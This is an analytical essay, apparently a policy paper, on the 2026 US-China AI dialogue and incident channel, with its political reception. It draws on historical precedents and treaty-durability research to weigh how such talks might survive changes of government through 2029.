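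Xi did have to avoid seeming to accept an American design. China had argued for years that the United Nations should lead in governing AI, and it had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position. The reporter said that the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. Guo did not answer directly, according to Sputnik's *Chinese foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism* (2026), also in Chinese. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said that China was also willing to talk to the Americans.

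The Chinese press gave the agreement more prominence than American politicians did. The business magazine Caixin put the incident channel in its headline, *China and US reach eight-point consensus, agree to set up channel for AI incidents* (2026), ahead of tariffs and the military memorandum. On 1 October, a commentary in the state outlet China Economic Net, *Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI* (2026), presented the dialogue as an example that two great powers were setting for the world. It also argued that countries which put up barriers to technology and trade only make innovation more expensive. Xi had made a similar point at the White House, saying that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

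The dialogue gave Chinese officials a respectable way to complain about chip controls without making the talks depend on them. This was a change from Geneva, where China's negotiators had turned to the controls almost at once. One reason may be that Xi now had less to gain by pressing the issue. Trump had already allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, and Chinese companies had ordered few. Bessent's explanation was that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. He had an interest in saying so, but the small number of orders suggests that American chips had become less useful as an inducement.

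Xi probably also wanted calm relations with Washington because he may seek a fourth term at the next Communist Party congress, due in 2027. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three meetings, while Xi had improved his position in the world. None of this shows how much Xi cares about the risks of AI, because a leader who wanted only the prestige of a summit would have signed the same text.

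### From Washington to Shenzhen

Officials were slow to say when the dialogue would meet. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, for the date and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn's *When will the China-US AI dialogue hold its first meeting?*

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That went further than the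 September texts, which had promised only an exchange of views. He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

The following Monday, 16 November, his colleagues at the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Around the same time, the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked whether this would affect the coming summit, Mao said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (Zeng 2026, *Foreign ministry: the two sides are in communication about the leaders' meeting*), but she did not threaten to cancel anything.

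The administration tightened chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which would have put any administration under pressure to look strict about chips. That is a simpler explanation than a deliberate effort to reassure hawks, as presidents did in the arms control cases by funding new weapons. Tighter chip controls could serve the same purpose for a president negotiating on AI, and the timing fits. But Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had disagreed about the restrictions, which suggests an argument inside the government more than a planned concession to senators.

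Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he counted this agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

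If China agrees with Bessent's account, the agreement extends the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is less firmly established. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and Bessent described the agreement once as covering any military decision and once as covering major operations. A commander could be "involved" by examining each target, or by approving a plan and leaving the rest to machines. Until the two governments publish a common text, a Chinese official could deny that Xi agreed to any of it.

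It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session, and neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions one. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply be the meeting of the two presidents. If so, they kept the promise, but they had little time for AI in an hour that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. It is just as possible that officials met without announcing it. Neither government has said that the incident channel is working.

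Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and Washington's changing politics would test the improvement in relations.

### Why so few people objected

The theory of the hawk's advantage suggests that Trump's reputation might explain why nobody in Congress fought the AI channel. He began a trade war with China in his first term and has never sounded anxious about AI. Cukierman and Tommasi's argument about leaders who act out of character applies to his views on AI as well as on China. When a president who dismisses talk of catastrophe agrees to an emergency channel, people may conclude that there is a good practical case for it.

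But by 2026 Trump was no longer an obvious hawk on China. He had relaxed the chip controls, held up arms for Taiwan and called Xi his friend. Wicker and McConnell attacked his gestures even though Trump was the one making them, much as Republicans had attacked Biden's in 2023. AI was the only subject on which they did not criticize him.

Party loyalty probably kept some Republicans quiet. The two senators who spoke most plainly had little to fear from Trump, since McConnell was retiring and Wicker was not up for election until 2030. Colleagues who would soon need Trump's support in a primary had more reason to be careful. But loyalty cannot explain why Democrats didn't object to the channel. Some of them had asked for a larger agreement, so they could hardly object to this one except by calling it too small.

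The letter from 17 senators is the best evidence that opinion on AI had changed. The senators opposed the president, but they told him to seek a formal, verified agreement with China and cited recent safety incidents as a reason. In most of the earlier cases, the opposition party had attacked the president for conceding too much. Still, 17 senators are half the number needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the number needed to approve one, and the letter does not show that Republicans or most voters had changed their minds.

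A simpler explanation is that Trump had agreed to very little. Biden's Geneva talks were also non-binding and restricted nobody, and they drew few attacks even though his opponents regarded him as weak on China. If a hawkish reputation protected such talks, Biden's should have drawn more criticism. The comparison is rough, because models became much more capable between Biden's talks and Trump's, and Republicans had other things to accuse Biden of. But it suggests that reputation matters less when a leader gives up nothing that critics value.

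Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models could change that. Good advice on testing a model includes how it fails and how its safeguards break, and much of that knowledge belongs to American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s were also useful, but a spying scandal ended them.

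## Keeping AI talks going when governments change

An agreement can end after an election in several ways, some of which attract almost no attention. A president can formally withdraw, as Trump did from the INF Treaty, but he then has to announce and defend the decision. He can also let an agreement expire, as happened with New START in February 2026. Congress can cut the funding, or the government can lose the people who did the work, as it did when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed in 1999. A dialogue can also stop because nobody arranges another meeting. The Geneva talks on AI ended this way, and the 2026 dialogue could too, since neither government has published a schedule beyond the exchange planned for November.

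Schmidt studied all the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that when a state formally withdraws from one, the other members later ratify fewer agreements with it. A president who merely stops scheduling meetings probably avoids most of that damage, because no one can say exactly when he broke off the talks.

Expiry dates force a decision, which can save an agreement as well as end it. The US-China science agreement of 1979, which House Republicans attacked in 2024, needed renewing about every five years. Biden's officials extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a new version that December, five weeks before Trump took office. They kept the agreement by limiting it to basic research and leaving out critical and emerging technologies, which in American usage include AI.

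### Do treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko examined 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and measured how long each stayed on the government's published list of agreements in force. About 5 percent were treaties and the rest were executive agreements. He estimated that a typical treaty had a 14 percent chance of ending within the period, compared with 40 percent for a typical executive agreement. (He also gives figures of 15 and 50 percent, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which aren't probabilities.) The gap remained after he controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate.

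Nyarko thinks treaties last longer than executive agreements because a president who takes the trouble to win over the Senate shows that he is serious. If so, the gap in durability should be widest when the president has weak support in the Senate. His estimates, which he calls preliminary evidence, imply that it is slightly wider then. In any given year, a treaty was about 27 percent as likely to end as an executive agreement when Senate support was weak, and about 31 percent as likely when it was strong.

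Presidents, however, choose which agreements to submit as treaties. In those years, no agreement could win a two-thirds vote without the other party, so every treaty in the data had supporters in both parties from the start. That alone could produce the gap between treaties and executive agreements. Suppose legal form makes no difference to whether an agreement lasts. A hundred agreements have support in both parties, and 10 percent of them end early. Another hundred lack it, and half end early. If presidents turn 50 of the agreements with support in both parties into treaties and make the other 150 executive agreements, 10 percent of the treaties will end early, compared with about 37 percent of the executive agreements.

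Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes a different objection. Nyarko's method counts an agreement as a failure when it drops off the list, even if the governments never meant it to last. In Koremenos's own sample, which included 76 agreements with American participation, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. Cooperation can also continue after an agreement ends. The United States sold cotton and other surplus farm products to Taiwan under four successive short agreements, adjusting the goods and their total value over time. She argues that short terms suit subjects where governments can't predict how an agreement will work, and that some permanent treaties survive because they require very little.

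AI changes fast enough that a short-term agreement with regular renewals might suit it better than a treaty. But each renewal would give opponents a scheduled chance to try to end the agreement.

Both studies cover binding agreements, so neither measures anything like the AI dialogue. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes non-binding agreements as increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. Hardly any comparable figures exist for non-binding agreements, because no general law required the government to report them to Congress until 2023.

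### New leaders and divided parties

Elections don't seem to make democracies less reliable partners. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Non-democracies became more likely to break an alliance early when a new leader with a different base of support took over, but such changes had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions.

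Mattes (2023) says in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that the later study covered every country with more than 500,000 people over a century. She gives two reasons for the result. Winning an election takes so many supporters that successive leaders share some of them, and legislatures, courts and officials can slow a leader who wants change.

The exception was trade, where democracies also changed course when a leader with different supporters took office. This is a concern for the AI dialogue, which began as part of the trade talks and is run by trade officials, though the finding applies to it only loosely because it concerns imports.

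Alliances are also more likely than talks with a rival to survive a change of government. Governments usually form them with countries their public already regards as friends, and may avoid alliances they expect a successor to break. Talks with a rival start with fewer supporters. Mattes predicted in 2023 that American policy on China would stay fairly consistent whoever won the next election. The rivalry did continue, but this did not protect the Geneva channel, which was too small for its loss to be noticed.

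New leaders can start talks as well as end them. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* reports that a rivalry becomes much more likely to end when the groups that keep a leader in office change. Trump let one AI dialogue lapse and began another within two years.

Democracies may not stay as steady as they were. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) argues that polarized parties push presidents towards executive agreements and non-binding commitments, which their successors can easily drop. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to imagine either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump responding to a crisis with an adversary. People tended to approve of a response if the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same response if the president was from the other party. A president who abandoned his predecessor's AI talks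 would therefore have little to fear from his own voters.

The selection problem also applies here, because presidents who lack support choose a weak legal form, and the same lack of support makes an agreement easy to abandon. Myrick's main case is the Iran deal, which Republicans would have attacked whatever its legal form.

Polarization may do more harm to future agreements than to existing ones. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports an October 2018 experiment with 2,000 British adults. Participants prompted to think about American polarization became less willing to enter new partnerships with the United States, though they did not expect it to break its existing security promises. PRC Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarises work by Webley-Brown and Sukin, who found that polarization lowered foreign trust whichever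 American party was in power. Chinese officials may reason differently from survey respondents, but they too have seen American promises change with the president.

### The hotline and the navies

According to Berkowitz, the 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, not the "red telephone" that some people compared the new AI channel to. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship.

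The 1964 Republican platform criticized the government for opening the hotline "with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". Nixon kept it anyway, and in 1971 he agreed with Moscow to add satellite links.

The incidents at sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped an American destroyer, the *Walker*, on two successive days. The two governments signed the agreement during Nixon's Moscow summit in 1972. It forbids captains to simulate attacks on the other side's ships and requires them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. The navies report incidents to each other and meet every year to review them. The agreement never went to the Senate, and it renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice.

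The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the navies still met, though later than planned. American naval leaders credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and it did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988 in a dispute over rights of passage.

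In 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular maritime safety talks. China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Some Chinese officials have compared such safety arrangements to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they might encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China.

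| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at sea (1972) | US-China maritime talks (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little publicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run by the military | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Useful to both sides | Yes | Yes | China had doubts |
| In bad times | Leaders used it | Meetings continued | China cancelled meetings |

The explanation that best fits all three cases is that a channel survives when both sides find it useful. A narrow purpose may help, and so may military control, since officers keep their posts when presidents change. But the Chinese talks had both and still stopped. Three cases can't prove much, and it is easy to assume that both sides valued a channel just because they kept it.

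Reports over the AI channel can reveal more than the navies' reports did. When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it, so a report gave little away. An AI incident may be known only to the company or government where it happened, so each side has reason to delay sending warnings, even though it would like to receive them. China has also sometimes declined to take calls, as in February 2023, when its defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

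### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial dialogues can continue when governments stop talking, but they can't commit anyone to anything. The best-known began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a report portraying the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. The charge had some basis, because Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend and seldom departed from their government's line.

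That permission also helped make the meetings useful, since the Soviet participants could report to people in power. Some of the Americans could too. Jerome Wiesner attended the conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. During the 1960s, American participants tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and Moscow accepted limits on them in 1972. American officials had been making the same argument, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists contributed.

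Two later dialogues deal with AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began discussing AI and security in 2019. Their meetings continued after the US presidency changed hands in 2021 and were still going on when the two governments first met in Geneva to discuss AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in October 2023, bring together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed limits on AI systems, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

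American participants still risk suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme against Chinese economic espionage, under which it charged several academics over their links with China. It dropped some of the cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. These cases did not concern AI dialogues, but a researcher who hopes for a government job could reasonably decline an invitation to Beijing after seeing them. If only people with no such ambitions attend, the meetings lose the access to officials that made Pugwash valuable.

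### Proposals for talks that last

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. The incidents at sea agreement supports this argument, because its yearly meetings gave officers practice with small problems. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

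Career staff would be the obvious choice to keep AI talks going when governments change, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987, after Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea for years. State Department officers run the American centre day and night, exchanging routine notices about missiles and military activity. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches even though it was suspending New START. Such staff can keep a line open through an election, but they pass on only what their governments have agreed to share. An AI channel would need some routine traffic, such as monthly tests or notices of minor incidents, or its operators would have little to do until the first crisis.

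Technical working groups have several advocates. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and other researchers argued in 2025 that rivals could cooperate most safely on verification methods and shared protocols, because these reveal less than work on the models themselves. In Shanghai that July, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a body in which countries' AI safety authorities would share information about risks and agree on standard tests. American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated in much this way in the 1990s, but had few defenders in Congress when the spying scandal broke. Choosing only safe subjects protects a working group but leaves out the failures that each side most needs to know about.

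Involving legislators early would address that weakness. Myrick wonders whether an Iran deal with support from both parties would have lasted longer. In 1985, Senate leaders set up a group of senators from both parties to observe the arms talks in Geneva. Its members, who included Nunn and Richard Lugar, knew the subject well by the time the INF Treaty reached the Senate. But observers make secrecy harder, and a hostile senator could use what he learned to attack the talks before they produced anything. For AI, a small group with regular private briefings might be a reasonable compromise.

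Some people want a firmer legal basis for the talks. In September 2026, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked for a formal agreement. This would be harder to abandon quietly, but it would need far more support than they had. Congress could take a smaller step by funding an office for the dialogue and requiring a yearly report. Myrick names the annual defence bill as one of the few measures that still attract support from both parties. The defence act for 2025 already declares that AI should not compromise the principle of human control over launching American nuclear weapons.

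A defence bill can also harm these talks. The defence bill for 2000 restricted military contacts with China, and any new provision on AI would invite similar amendments. Congress also could not reliably make an unwilling president negotiate, because his administration could repeat the Justice Department's 2011 argument that the Constitution leaves diplomacy to the president.

A third country could host the talks. Singapore did this for researchers in April 2025, when scientists from American and Chinese institutions met there and helped draw up a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. A neutral host spares both leaders the criticism that comes with receiving a rival's officials at home. Switzerland hosted the government talks in 2024, but those talks did not lead to a second meeting. A host would help more if both governments made it responsible for calling the next session.

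### From January 2027 to January 2029

The new Congress meets in early January 2027, days before the trade truce expires on January 10. Democrats will run the committees, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Democratic control makes hearings on the dialogue more likely, and members may ask why it does so little. A treaty would still need many Republican votes. The greater danger that winter is that Beijing suspends everything the trade officials handle, including AI, because of a quarrel over tariffs or a Democratic push for tighter chip controls.

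The Communist Party congress should take place in the autumn of 2027. Research by Leeds and Mattes suggests little reason to expect a sudden change if Xi stays, since his base of support would be much the same. If he leaves unexpectedly, the risk of sudden change would be greater than after an American election. Either way, many officials will change posts. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who has led China's side in the trade talks with Bessent, is past the usual retirement age. A dialogue that depends on his working relationship with Bessent could lose both men within about a year of each other.

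Americans choose a new president in November 2028, and Trump can't run again. Candidates in both parties will spend much of that year trying to sound tough on China, so officials would do better to settle the channel's staffing and definitions by the end of 2027. They could also have the channel continue unless someone acts to stop it, as the incidents at sea agreement does. If the two governments schedule a spring 2029 meeting before the election, the next president will have to cancel it publicly to end the dialogue.
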